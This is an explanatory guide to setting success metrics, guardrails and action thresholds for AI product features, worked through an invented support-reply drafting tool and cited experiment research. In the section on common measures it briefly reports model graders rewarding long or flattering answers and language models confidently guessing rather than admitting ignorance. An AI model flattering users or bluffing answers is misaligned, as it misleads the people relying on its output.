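# Success metrics for AI features and checks for second-order effects

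## What success metrics and second-order effects are

A success metric is the number a product team has agreed to judge a feature by. A second-order effect is a consequence that arises because people or data change in response to the feature, and it may appear only after the success metric has looked good for months. A team has to deal with both when it adds an AI feature, which here means any part of a product whose output comes from a trained model, such as a suggested reply, a summary, a ranked list, or a chat answer.

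The calculations from here on use one invented example. A company gives its customer-support staff a tool that reads each incoming message and drafts a reply. Staff can send the draft unchanged, edit it or discard it.

### From outcome to threshold

Five terms describe how a team judges such a tool. The figures in the right-hand column are invented.

| Term | Meaning | In the invented support tool |
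|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The benefit the team wants the feature to bring about | A customer's problem solved for good |
| Success metric | The number the team has agreed to judge the feature by | Share of customers who do not write again about the same problem within 14 days |
| Proxy | Something easy to measure that stands in for an outcome that is hard to measure | Share of drafts that staff send without editing |
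| Guardrail metric | A number that must not get worse while the success metric improves | Complaints per 1,000 conversations |
| Threshold | The value of a metric at which the team has promised to act | At 12 complaints per 1,000, the team switches the tool off for billing questions |

Most success metrics are proxies to some degree. For example, the 14-day figure in the table counts customers who gave up as customers whose problems went away.

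Teams accept proxies mainly because outcomes take a long time to appear. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants agreed that platforms care about results over a quarter or a year but cannot run ordinary experiments long enough to see them. The platforms' standard problem is to use seven days of clicks, likes and return visits to predict how many people will use a service daily in six months' time.

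Even when a team can measure an outcome in time, the measurement may be imprecise. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) covers 262 experiments on one platform. The platform's "north star", the metric that best expresses a company's long-term aim, was profit during the experiment and the four weeks after it. It was the least reliably measured of the 70 metrics in the archive. The data come from one company, but the proposed explanation is general: companies choose a north star because it captures something important that changes slowly, and short experiments measure such things badly. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) derives a way to weight a proxy metric and the north star together. The proxy gets more weight the more closely its true movements have followed the north star's in past experiments.

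Guardrails exist because a metric can rise for bad reasons. *Introduction and Motivation* (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020), the opening chapter of a textbook on online experiments, describes how Microsoft's search engine Bing lengthened its ad headlines and raised revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States. A team that cared only about revenue could also have raised it by filling the page with ads. The headline change counted as a success because the key measures of user experience did not get significantly worse.

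A requirement that a metric "must not get worse" needs a margin before anyone can test it, because no experiment can show that a number has not moved at all. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how the music service Spotify handles this. In the paper's example, a change aims to raise the minutes of music people play, and podcast minutes serve as a guardrail so that music does not grow at the podcasts' expense. If δ is the true effect on podcast minutes and ε is the largest loss the company will tolerate, the experiment has to rule out δ ≤ −ε. Finding no significant drop is much weaker evidence, because a small and noisy experiment will miss almost any drop. The paper's basic rule for releasing a change requires an improvement in at least one success metric and a pass on every guardrail.

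A threshold specifies what a team will do in response to a measurement, and teams often leave it out. *Results-Actionability Gap* (Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people who build products on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind chatbots. One interviewee described their team as "collecting data without a plan". The interviewee had asked colleagues what they would do if the product scored 0.5 on "groundedness", meaning how far its answers rest on the customer's own documents. The best reply was that they would watch for trends. When the interviewee asked whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product, nobody answered.

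### Why AI features are harder to judge

An AI feature is harder to test than a currency converter. The same input can give different outputs, and a result that is wrong for one user may be right for another.

A language model may answer the same question differently on each run. Developers can often lower a setting called temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, but setting it to zero does not guarantee identical answers. *GYROval* (2026) cites a test in which the company Thinking Machines Lab ran one model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. The variation came from how the hardware grouped requests, and it disappeared once the company used software that kept the grouping from affecting the output.

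Variation between runs matters less for averages than for single cases. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote test cases for the same 43 software requirements three times. The success rate stayed close to 96% on every run, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the requirements. So a team can still measure an AI feature, but it has to judge a sample of outputs, because a single demonstration, good or bad, shows very little.

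Errors are also harder to see. Ordinary software often fails with a crash or an error message, but a language model that has no answer may make one up in the same confident prose as its correct answers. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested models on questions about things that did not exist, and the median model made up an answer to roughly one question in four, even under its best settings. The rate varied enormously between models, so this figure cannot predict the error rate of a particular product, but it shows why a team cannot treat a finished-looking answer as a sign of success. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people tend to mistake polish for reliability, and they cite the lawyers who filed a court brief containing six cases that a language model had made up.

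Many tasks have no agreed right answer to check against. One interviewee told van der Maden and colleagues about test sessions in which the product did something only loosely related to the user's request. The engineers saw a bug, but the user was delighted. A tester found another team's chatbot patronising, which nobody on the team had noticed. The team accepted the complaint but could not tell from it whether to change the model's instructions, the length of its replies or the order of the conversation. Of the 19 people interviewed, 17 had trouble turning results into improvements. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited partly through their own professional networks, but interviewees at both start-ups and large companies reported the difficulty.

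Users also adjust to changes over time. Sigerson and colleagues cite an experiment in which Bing deliberately made its search results worse. People put more effort into rewording their queries to get the same task done, and gradually lost confidence and came back less often. A team counting queries in the first week could have mistaken the extra searches for enthusiasm. Facebook saw the opposite pattern when it limited notifications to the relevant ones. Time spent on the service fell at first, but after a year it was higher than among users who still got every notification.

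Such reversals are uncommon. The workshop's experts mostly thought that short-run and long-run effects point the same way, and in 95% of 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. This is good evidence that a team should not assume every early gain from an ordinary product change is false, but it is weaker evidence for AI features. The experts said that changes to the quality or relevance of content are one of the areas where reversals are concentrated. They also warned that short-run metrics can be a poor guide when a company launches a new product or radically changes an old one. Some effects, such as a person losing a skill, may also take longer than two months to appear.

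### Second-order effects

*User Needs*, a chapter of a design guidebook from Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) group, defines second-order effects as "the consequences of the consequences" of an action. For measurement, it helps to narrow this by asking what had to change for the effect to occur. Suppose the invented support tool drafts a reply with the wrong refund amount and the customer receives it. This is a first-order effect because it comes directly from the output, and a better model would remove it. If staff stop checking refund amounts after three months of mostly correct drafts, that is a second-order effect because their behavior has changed. A better model might make them even less likely to check.

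Four kinds of second-order effects matter most for AI features. Over-reliance means that people accept wrong AI output or delegate work to the AI that they should not. Lost skill shows up as a fall in unassisted performance, which is how well a person does the task without the AI. Displaced behaviour is something people do less than they did before the feature, such as asking an experienced colleague, or work that has moved to someone else. A feedback loop occurs when the feature's output changes the data the team later uses to train or judge it, as when the support tool learns from past replies that it largely wrote.

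Second-order effects can also be good. For example, a new support employee may learn the company's refund rules from reading good drafts. We don't know how common the harmful effects are. Ibrahim and colleagues examined 1,339 entries in a public database of AI incidents and found that over-reliance had accounted for a sustained share of them over the past decade. But reported incidents can't be used to calculate how often over-reliance occurs, and the researchers acknowledge that the evidence of harm from over-reliance on language models consists largely of isolated cases. They attribute this partly to a lack of good measures. That is plausible, but the evidence could also be sparse because the problem is small, and only measurement can show which explanation is right.

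### Reliance, trust and heavy use

Reliance is acting on an AI output. Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that the system will help a person reach a goal when the result is uncertain and the person could lose something. Lee and See (2004) make this distinction in *Trust in automation*. They use a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.

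Circumstances often prevent people from acting on their trust or distrust of a tool. An operator may trust an automatic system but leave it off because there is no time to switch it on. In the invented support team, someone who thinks poorly of the drafts may send them anyway at five o'clock with forty customers waiting. A survey asking staff whether they trust the tool would miss both cases, so a team that wants to know about reliance has to observe what people do. A log of what staff sent, however, would not show what they think of the tool.

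People can over-rely on a system by accepting output that is wrong, or under-rely on it by rejecting or ignoring output that is right. Over-reliance has long been documented in transport. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Their example of under-reliance is paper-mill operators who refused to use automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. A team that reduces one of these failures without monitoring the other may make the other more common.

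Heavy use alone is not over-reliance. Take two invented members of the support staff, Ana and Ben, who each receive 100 drafts, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. Ana sends the 90 right ones and discards the 10 wrong ones. Ben sends only 50, but 8 of those are wrong, and among the 50 he discards are 48 that were right. Ana uses the tool almost twice as much and never over-relies on it. Ben over-relies 8 times and under-relies 48 times. The usage figures would point a worried manager at the wrong person. (The formulas for such counts come later, with the measurement of over-reliance.)

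Ana might still be dependent on the tool. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish over-reliance, a failure in a particular instance, from dependence, a pattern of letting the system replace one's own judgement and learning over time. Either can occur without the other. Ana's perfect record with the drafts doesn't show whether she can still write a decent reply when the tool is down. Whether losing a skill matters depends on the tool and the skill. Few people mind that calculators have slowed their mental arithmetic, because calculators are very reliable and the lost skill is narrow. Language models are less reliable, and the skills at stake, such as writing and judgement, are much broader.

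### Where the practice comes from

The practice of judging features by an agreed metric comes from online experiments, or A/B tests, in which a company shows a change to a random group of users and compares them with a group that does not get it. The method shares its statistical roots with randomised medical trials. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (Kohavi, Tang and colleagues, 2020) reports that Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft each run more than 20,000 such experiments a year, and that about two-thirds of the ideas they tested failed to improve the metric they were designed to improve. Agreeing on the metric in advance matters because a single experiment yields hundreds or thousands of metrics, and at least one will nearly always have gone up.

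Concern about how automation affects its users has a separate origin in human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. In 1997 the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and the engineer Victor Riley sorted the ways people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, and disuse is neglect of it, which they traced mostly to false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without regard for how this affects human performance, leaving the operator with whatever work remains. This last category is close to what product teams now call an unforeseen second-order effect.

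Google PAIR's *People + AI Guidebook* (2019) brought success metrics and second-order effects together for product managers and designers, drawing on the experience of more than a hundred people in Google's product teams, in industry and in universities. It is professional advice, valuable for its procedure. In the worksheet *User Needs + Defining Success*, a team takes about an hour to agree how it will measure whether the feature works and to consider the second-order effects. The team fills in a sentence that ties a metric to a threshold and an action, then checks whether a definition of success that suits day 1 will still suit day 1,000. An hour is not long for this, and the guidebook calls second-order effects "notoriously difficult to predict". The worksheet ends with space for the date and attendees of the next review.

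## Writing the criterion: metric, threshold and action

Google PAIR's worksheet gives a team one sentence to complete. If a chosen metric for the feature drops below, or goes above, a chosen threshold, the team will take a chosen action. For the invented support tool, the completed sentence could be:

> If the share of tickets solved without a repeat contact within seven days drops below 68% while staff use the drafting tool, we will switch the drafts off and review them.

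The invented company employs 200 human support agents, who answer 10,000 tickets a week. Before the tool arrived, 70% of tickets, or 7,000 a week, led to no repeat contact within seven days. The company has promised to act if this falls below 68%, or 6,800 tickets, which would mean that more than 200 extra customers a week have to write again. The team shortened its original 14-day window to seven days to get results a week sooner, but a ticket now counts as solved even if the customer writes again on day nine.

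### From the user's need to a metric

A team that starts from the feature tends to define success as people using it. The problem statement "Staff need drafted replies" already contains the solution, so any tool that produces drafts will satisfy it. A statement such as "Customers wait two days for answers that staff have written hundreds of times" lets the team consider whether drafts or a better help page would be the right remedy. Google PAIR recommends asking how the team might solve the problem before asking whether AI can solve it.

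OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) suggests writing the system's purpose in plain terms, such as "Convert qualified inbound emails into scheduled demos while staying on brand." The phrase "while staying on brand" is already a rough guardrail. For the support tool, the purpose might be to give customers a correct answer sooner without making them write twice.

A team should choose the outcome before it lists any metrics. In the US government's digital.gov guide *Testing and assessment*, stakeholders first brainstorm the outcomes they expect from a good design, then list ways to measure them. A team that starts from its analytics dashboard will probably settle on an outcome it can already measure.

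Turning an outcome into a number is the hard part. *Measuring the User Experience on a Large Scale* (Rodden, Hutchinson and Fu, 2010) proposes a method from Google that goes from goals to signals to metrics. A signal is something people do or feel that would show whether the goal has been met. It should change when the user's experience gets better or worse, and not otherwise. Signs of failure, such as an abandoned task, a press of "undo" or a repeat contact, are often easier to spot than signs of success.

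The method was a response to the numbers most companies tracked, such as page views and weekly active users. Page views can rise because people like a feature or because they are lost in it. Weekly active users could in theory rise even if all of last week's users had left. Rodden and her co-authors therefore sorted user-centred metrics into five categories, whose initials spell HEART. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the invented tool.

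| Category | What it covers | Possible metric for the support tool |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Attitudes, such as satisfaction | Agents' average rating of the drafts in a monthly survey |
| Engagement | How often or how deeply people use the product | Drafts opened per agent per week |
| Adoption | New users who start | Share of agents who send at least one draft in the first month |
| Retention | Earlier users who are still there | Share of those agents still sending drafts three months later |
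| Task success | Completion, speed and errors | Share of tickets solved without a repeat contact |

A team doesn't need a metric from every row. The Gmail team chose an engagement metric, the share of active users who visited on five or more days in the past week, and found that it strongly predicted who would still be using Gmail later. Engagement suits a product people are free to leave, but Rodden and colleagues warn that it may mean little when people use a product as part of their job. In the support team, it might mainly reflect how firmly managers had told staff to use the drafts.

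The chosen metric then needs a counting rule. Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a chapter on setting reliability targets for online services, separates what a team wants to measure from how it will measure it, because one idea can have several imperfect implementations. For example, a company could check for "no repeat contact about the same problem" by counting every new message from the same customer, which will include unrelated questions, or by asking agents to tag repeats, though busy agents will miss some. Either rule can work, but switching rules halfway through would change the number by more than the tool does. The chapter also recommends expressing a metric as good events divided by all events, so that it doesn't rise just because the company has more customers.

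Scores for the model alone are a poor substitute for such a metric. Google's *Measuring success*, a page from its machine-learning course, describes a hypothetical model that predicts with 95% quality which customers are about to leave. After the company deploys it, even more customers leave, perhaps because the predictions come too late for anyone to act on them.

A low score can also be harmless. OpenAI's *Eval-Driven System Design* describes a hypothetical system that reads receipts and decides which ones accountants should audit. The system gets the shop's name wrong 85% of the time, by far its worst score, but these mistakes have no visible effect on the audit decisions. A team that set a threshold for shop names would spend weeks fixing them for no apparent benefit.

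The HEART paper reports that the method was used on more than 20 Google products, but it doesn't compare those teams with teams that didn't use HEART. HEART ends with a metric on a dashboard, and the PAIR sentence starts with a metric and ends with an action, so a team can use HEART first and then write the PAIR sentence.

### Threshold, action, owner and date

Much published advice covers the metric and threshold but not the action. Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations* recommends criteria that are specific, measurable, achievable and relevant. It replaces "The model should classify sentiments well" with a score of at least 0.85 on 10,000 varied posts held back for testing, which is 5% better than the current system. The new criterion is much better, but it doesn't specify what to do if the model scores 0.84.

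A team with no better basis for a target can start from current performance. In the *Implementing SLOs* example, a game service answers 97.123% of requests successfully over four weeks, and the proposed target is 97%. Google treats such a figure as a first guess to refine, since it may be stricter than users need. A target of 100% is always wrong, because something will eventually fail and the team could never risk a change.

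The invented team starts from its 70% and asks how many extra failed tickets would outweigh faster replies. It settles on 200 a week, which gives 68%. (Whether an experiment can reliably detect a two-point drop is a matter for the launch experiment.)

The action should be specific enough that an outsider could tell whether it had happened. In Google PAIR's example of an imaginary running app, the team should check its model if users reject, on average, more than 20% of suggested playlists and routes. Checking could mean anything from a glance at a chart to a month's work. A second rule is more definite. If people open the app often but complete runs only 25% of the time, the team will talk to users and may change how often it sends notifications. "Switch the drafts off" is clearer still, because the drafts are either on or off.

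Site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running, have written down such promises for years. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out a model policy for a fictional game service. If the service fails on more than 0.1% of requests over four weeks, the team halts all releases except urgent fixes and security patches until the service is back on target. The policy lists its author, reviewer and approver, and a date about a year later for revisiting it. It also says that the halt is not a punishment, which matters because people who expect blame have a reason to dispute the number.

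The policy also lists exceptions in advance. For example, the team may carry on with other work if a company-wide network failure caused the errors. The support tool needs a similar clause, because a courier strike would make thousands of customers write twice no matter who drafted the replies. The invented team therefore agrees that the switch-off doesn't apply if the solved rate has fallen just as far among agents working without drafts.

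The PAIR sentence has no blank for an owner, and the worksheet's review box has space only for a date and attendees, so an owner is worth adding. Google wants each target to belong to someone with the authority to trade new features against reliability, usually the product manager. It warns that without an agreed commitment to act, the target becomes just another figure in a report. In the invented company, the owner is the head of support, who can switch the drafts off without asking anyone. She reviews the number every Monday for the first three months and then monthly.

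### Checking the sentence

The worksheet has a team test each version of its sentence with a few questions.

An average can hide harm to a small group of users. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 weekly tickets are in Polish and the tool drafts replies in poor Polish. If the solved rate for those tickets falls from 70% to 50%, 100 more customers have to write again each week, but the overall rate falls only to 69%, which is still above the 68% threshold. A team can catch this by setting a separate minimum for any group it has reason to worry about, measured over a longer period because the group is small.

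**How might the metric harm some users?** Agents who take the hardest tickets will have the lowest solved rates. If managers use the metric to rank individuals, those agents will rank low through no fault of their own, and others will learn to avoid hard tickets. The invented team therefore writes in the criterion that it is to be used to judge the tool, never individual agents. (The section on guarding against metrics that reward the wrong behaviour covers this kind of gaming.)

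Early results can make a feature look better or worse than it will prove to be over time. After a major redesign of iGoogle, Google's personalised homepage, user satisfaction fell and then recovered. Rodden and colleagues conclude that the dip probably reflected dislike of change. A strict threshold in the first week could have led Google to drop a design that people came to like. For the support tool, the team might act only after two bad weeks in a row, or sooner if complaints also rise.

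By day 1,000, the 70% baseline may no longer be a fair comparison. If a new help page now answers the easy questions, only hard tickets reach the agents, and 65% might be an excellent result. Google PAIR gives the example of an app that optimises for the number of shares, which seems sensible at first but may eventually send people too many notifications. That metric needs replacing, whereas the support team may only need a new baseline, and a review date gives the team an occasion to notice this.

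### False alarms, misses and when to show a draft

A criterion for the whole tool leaves open when the tool should offer a draft at all. It can make two kinds of mistake. It can show a draft that is wrong, a false alarm (or false positive), or withhold one that would have been right, a miss (or false negative). Two measures describe the balance:

- Precision is the share of the drafts shown that are right.
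- Recall is the share of all the right drafts that the tool shows.

Showing fewer drafts usually raises precision and lowers recall. Google PAIR warns against giving false positives and false negatives equal weight by default. A fire alarm that misses a fire is much worse than one that goes off over burnt toast, while a listener can skip a bad song recommendation with one press.

In the support team, both mistakes have a price in minutes. Suppose a right draft saves an agent 6 minutes. A wrong one costs 12, because the agent reads it, finds the error and starts again. If *p* is the chance that a draft is right, showing it saves on average

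6*p* − 12(1 − *p*) = 18*p* − 12 minutes.

This is positive only when *p* is above 12/18, or 2/3. In general, if a right output saves *B* and a wrong one loses *C*, the tool should show an output only when *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

The rule applies to each draft, so a good average is not enough. Suppose 80% of the tool's drafts are right overall, but 95% of those for the 6,000 simple tickets are right and only 57.5% of those for the 4,000 complicated ones. Accuracy on the complicated tickets is below two-thirds.

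| Rule (invented figures) | Right drafts shown | Wrong drafts shown | Precision | Recall | Staff time saved per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show every draft | 8,000 | 2,000 | 80% | 100% | 400 hours |
| Show drafts on simple tickets only | 5,700 | 300 | 95% | 71% | 510 hours |

Withholding 4,000 drafts saves another 110 hours a week, even though 2,300 of them were right. A team that counted only the right drafts it showed would have chosen to show every draft.

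A team that used the F1 score, the measure behind Anthropic's 0.85, would also wrongly conclude that the tool gets worse when it stops drafting replies to complicated tickets. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum. It falls from 0.89 to 0.81 after this change because it ignores the fact that a wrong draft loses twice what a right one saves. A team using the PAIR worksheet avoids this mistake by writing down whether it will favour precision or recall, why, and what users will lose as a result.

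The same calculation appears in research on why language models make things up. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model does best by always guessing. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a target *t*, with a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. A target of 2/3 gives a penalty of 2, the ratio of 12 minutes to 6. (The paper pairs a target of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

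Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match the penalties in general tests to real-world harm, because the harm depends on the application and its users. A product team knows both, so it can match them more easily, and it can set different penalties for different tickets. If the company spends 54 minutes correcting and apologizing for a wrong refund amount, the tool should draft a billing reply only when its chance of being right exceeds 54/60, or 90%.

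Programmers already use a product built on this sum. Cursor, a code editor, suggests the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one they reject and 0 for silence, so that suggesting pays only above a 25% chance of acceptance. The threshold can be low because ignoring a bad suggestion takes a moment. (The real reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.)

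The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The benefit was fewer interruptions. Acceptance is still a proxy, because a programmer can accept code that turns out to be wrong.

All of this depends on knowing *p*, and a model's stated confidence may be inaccurate. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to follow a confidence target given in the prompt. An earlier method based on the same penalty had produced a model that behaved almost identically whatever the target. With the new method, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions the model declined from about 19% to 49%. The accuracy of its answers rose from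 about 68% to 81%, still well short of the 90% target.

The support team should therefore test its tool's confidence scores before relying on them. It can run the tool on a few thousand old tickets, have experienced agents mark each draft right or wrong, and group the drafts by score. It should set the cut-off at the score where the share of right drafts passes two-thirds, even if that score is 0.8.

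### One combined criterion or several

A team can combine everything it cares about into one number or keep several metrics separate. *Metrics for Experimentation and the Overall Evaluation Criterion* (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020) favours combining them where possible. Its overall evaluation criterion is a single measure that a team can compute during a short experiment and believes has a causal effect on long-term goals. To build it, the team decides in advance how much of one metric is worth how much of another, which settles conflicts between them.

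That decision is also the difficulty. Suppose the invented team combines everything into staff time. Drafts on simple tickets save 510 hours a week. If the solved rate falls to 67% and each of the 300 extra repeat contacts takes 15 minutes to answer, staff spend 75 hours on them. The combined score is 435 hours saved, which looks like a success even though 67% is below the threshold for switching the drafts off. The score omits the burden on customers of having to make contact again. The team could assign a value to that burden, but the whole result would then depend on a figure nobody has measured.

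Schultzberg and colleagues also raise practical objections to a combined criterion. Developing a good one usually takes long research and wide agreement within a company, a large company may be too diverse for a single criterion, and people struggle to interpret a complicated formula when its value changes. They prefer separate metrics and a rule, written in advance, for which combinations of results lead to a release.

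If an improvement in any one of several success metrics is enough for a release, each extra metric adds another chance of a lucky result, so every metric needs a stricter test. A change has to pass all of its guardrails, however, so each extra guardrail makes it more likely that a harmless change will be blocked. If five independent guardrails each have an 80% chance of passing a harmless change, it will pass all five only about a third of the time (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). The experiment has to be larger to compensate, which is a good reason not to add guardrails just to satisfy stakeholders.

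For a single feature, one success metric with a few guardrails is usually better than a combined criterion. Google recommends a similar approach for models, with one metric to optimise and "acceptability goals" that the model must meet. For example, a team might tune a fraud detector to catch as much fraud as possible while keeping its precision above a set level. A combined criterion makes more sense for a company that runs hundreds of experiments on the same product, because the effort of agreeing on the weights is spread across them.

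### Two criteria that need repair

*Measuring success* ends with a quiz question on how to judge a language model that works as a customer-support agent. The answer marked correct is that the share of resolved cases requiring a human falls from 72% to 50%. Google is right that this figure is quantifiable, but it measures the company's saving and could improve while customers do worse. A chatbot that hides the "speak to a person" button would lower it. The metric also covers only resolved cases, so customers who give up either drop out of the count or, if the system closes silent cases automatically, appear as successes that needed no human.

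The repair is to count every contact and compare like with like, since the chatbot will probably handle the easier questions:

> For each type of question, we will measure the share of contacts that end without a repeat contact within seven days. If the chatbot's share is more than two percentage points below the staff's, we will send that type of question to staff first.

The fall from 72% to 50% can stay as a measure of savings, but it is good news only while this condition holds. A customer who gives up still looks like a solved case, so somebody should also contact a sample of customers who stopped getting in touch.

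Gothelf's *How to write OKRs for an AI product* provides the second example. (OKRs, or objectives and key results, are a common format for company goals.) For a feature whose output users can compare with a transcript, he proposes cutting, from 60% to 30%, the share of sessions in which they open the transcript to check facts. He is right to measure reliance by what people do rather than by a survey. But people may check less either because the output has improved or because they have stopped being careful, so the team could meet this target even if the output got worse without users noticing.

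A repaired version looks at what gets through when nobody checks:

> Each month, we will sample 500 sessions in which the user accepted the output without opening the transcript. If more than 2% of them contain an error that matters, we will display the relevant passage beside each claim.

The team also has to define "an error that matters" before it sees the sample. Similarly, the fuller example on Anthropic's page requires 90% of errors to be merely inconvenient, and the page notes that a real team would have to define "inconvenient". Once the error rate is under control, less checking is a benefit, because users save time on output they can reasonably trust.

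### Who should be in the room

Google PAIR asks that at least user-experience, product and engineering staff take part. OpenAI adds people who know the work itself, such as salespeople for a sales tool, and says that technical teams should not judge alone what serves customers best. This advice hardly favours OpenAI's own products, although the company sells the models in question. For the support tool, two or three agents who will use the drafts should join, because they know which wrong answers are easy to miss. The owner and whoever would carry out the switch-off also need to attend, since people can easily break a promise that someone else made for them. Customers are unlikely to attend, so somebody should bring fifty recent tickets from people who had to write twice.

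Disagreement in the meeting is useful. Rodden and colleagues found that team members may have different ideas of what a project is for, and they recommend collecting all of them before looking for consensus. If the team disagrees about how good the drafts are, reading the drafts will settle more than discussing them. OpenAI suggests reviewing 50 to 100 early outputs and sorting the errors by type, which a small group can do in an afternoon.

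Arguments about values are harder to settle, because no number of drafts will show how many minutes of staff time one frustrated customer is worth. Each person can privately write down the lowest solved rate they would accept, and the group can then discuss the differences. If the head of support writes 69% and the finance manager writes 60%, they disagree about what the tool is for, and it is much better to learn this before launch. If they still can't agree, the owner decides and records the reasons.

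It is better to argue about a threshold before the tool crosses it, because afterwards people's careers and budgets depend on the answer. Thurgood's policy sends any dispute about the calculation or the required action to the chief technology officer. The invented company chooses its chief operating officer instead, who runs neither the support team nor the team that built the tool. The drafts stay off until she decides.

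## Checking that the metric tracks real benefit

A team can define a precise success criterion using a metric that has little to do with the benefit the team wants. Several steps lie between a model's test score and a customer's solved problem, and an improvement can disappear at any of them.

### The chain from score to outcome

The table follows the invented support tool from the measure that is easiest to collect to the one that matters.

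| Stage | Measure in the invented support tool | Why a good figure may mean little |
|---|---|---|
| Model score | Share of test drafts that experienced agents mark right | The test tickets are a year old and contain no questions about the new subscription plan |
| Use | Share of drafts that agents open | Agents open the draft to copy the order number, then write their own reply |
| Accepted output | Share of drafts that agents send | The reply promises a refund that the finance team still has to approve |
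| Finished work | Tickets closed per week | The customer doesn't understand the answer and gives up |
| Outcome | Problems solved for good, estimated from repeat contacts | The agent would have solved the problem anyway |

Suppose agents send the tool's drafts on 3,000 tickets in a week and 2,400 of those customers don't write again. Agents solved most tickets before the tool existed, so it doesn't get credit for all 2,400. If they would have solved 2,340 of these without it, the tool added 60. You can only estimate that 2,340 by looking at similar tickets that agents handled without drafts, which is one reason to run a launch experiment.

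A draft can also help an agent who doesn't accept it. When an agent learns the refund rule from a draft and then writes a better reply herself, the draft still counts as rejected. If acceptance is low, the team should watch a few agents at work before concluding that the drafts are useless.

### What the common measures capture

| Measure | What it captures | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | How well a model does on a fixed set of tasks | The product's users, instructions or interface differ from the test's |
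| Grading by another model | Whether outputs meet written criteria, at low cost | The grader prefers long or flattering answers |
| Active users | Whether people open the feature | Managers require it, or people keep retrying because it failed |
| Acceptance rate | Whether an output looked good enough to use | People stop checking, or different people start using the feature |
| Thumbs-up | The immediate reaction of those who press the button | Few people press it, and they do so before they know whether the answer worked |
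| Satisfaction survey | How people feel about the feature | Unhappy users have already left, or people misjudge how much time they save |
| Cases closed without a human | Work the company's staff did not have to do | Customers gave up |

Benchmark scores are the metric furthest from the outcome. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) uses the term "proxy displacement" for treating a convenient metric as a valid measure of something complex without evidence that it is one. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 conference articles, warns that weak links between a test's tasks and the ability it claims to measure often go unrecognised. Even a sound score may not carry over to the product, because developers usually test a model through a programming interface (an API), while most people use it in a chatbot (*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*,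 2026). According to *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), models with similar capability scores can also behave differently enough that their effects on users differ. Benchmarks are therefore useful for ruling out models that can't do the job, but much less useful for choosing between models that can.

Grading by another model tests the product more directly, because the grader can read the product's own outputs. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes a common failure in which the grader scores version A above version B, the company releases A, and users hate it. Graders often give higher scores to longer and more elaborate answers, whatever their quality. Flattery similarly raises scores on inexpensive measures in general, so an answer that opens with "You're absolutely right!" may score well but do little for the user.

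Acceptance depends on the person as well as the output. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that developers who accepted a suggestion had typically accepted more earlier suggestions, and a larger share of them, than those who didn't. If the invented company first gives its tool to keen volunteers and then to all 200 agents, the acceptance rate will probably fall even though the drafts are the same.

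Thumbs-up ratings tend to cover only a small share of an AI feature's output. If agents rate 120 of 6,000 drafts and approve of 108, the team can truthfully report 90% approval, but it doesn't know what agents thought of the other 5,880.

### The Bing bug

Some measures are worse than incomplete because the team is wrong about which direction is good. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which a bug made Bing show very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%. Two of the top goals of Bing's executives were its share of all searches and its revenue per search, so the bug looked like a success by the company's own measures.

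People were rewording searches that had failed, as in the deliberate test that Sigerson and colleagues cite. They also clicked on more ads, which had become more useful relative to the bad results. Kohavi and his co-authors compare this to a shop that raises its prices and earns more revenue for a while before customers go elsewhere.

To find out which way the number should move, they split it into three parts:

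queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

The number of users can't be used to judge the search engine, because the experiment's design fixes it for each group. A session is a stretch of searching that ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. If the search engine improves, sessions per user should rise because satisfied people come back, and queries per session should fall because people find answers more quickly.

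Suppose a user has 10 sessions a month and makes 2 queries in each, for a total of 20. If a bug worsens the results and the user makes 2.2 queries per session, the total rises 10% to 22. A better search engine might lead to 11 sessions with 1.7 queries each, and the total would fall 6.5% to 18.7. A team that judged the two changes by total queries would release the bug and reject the improvement.

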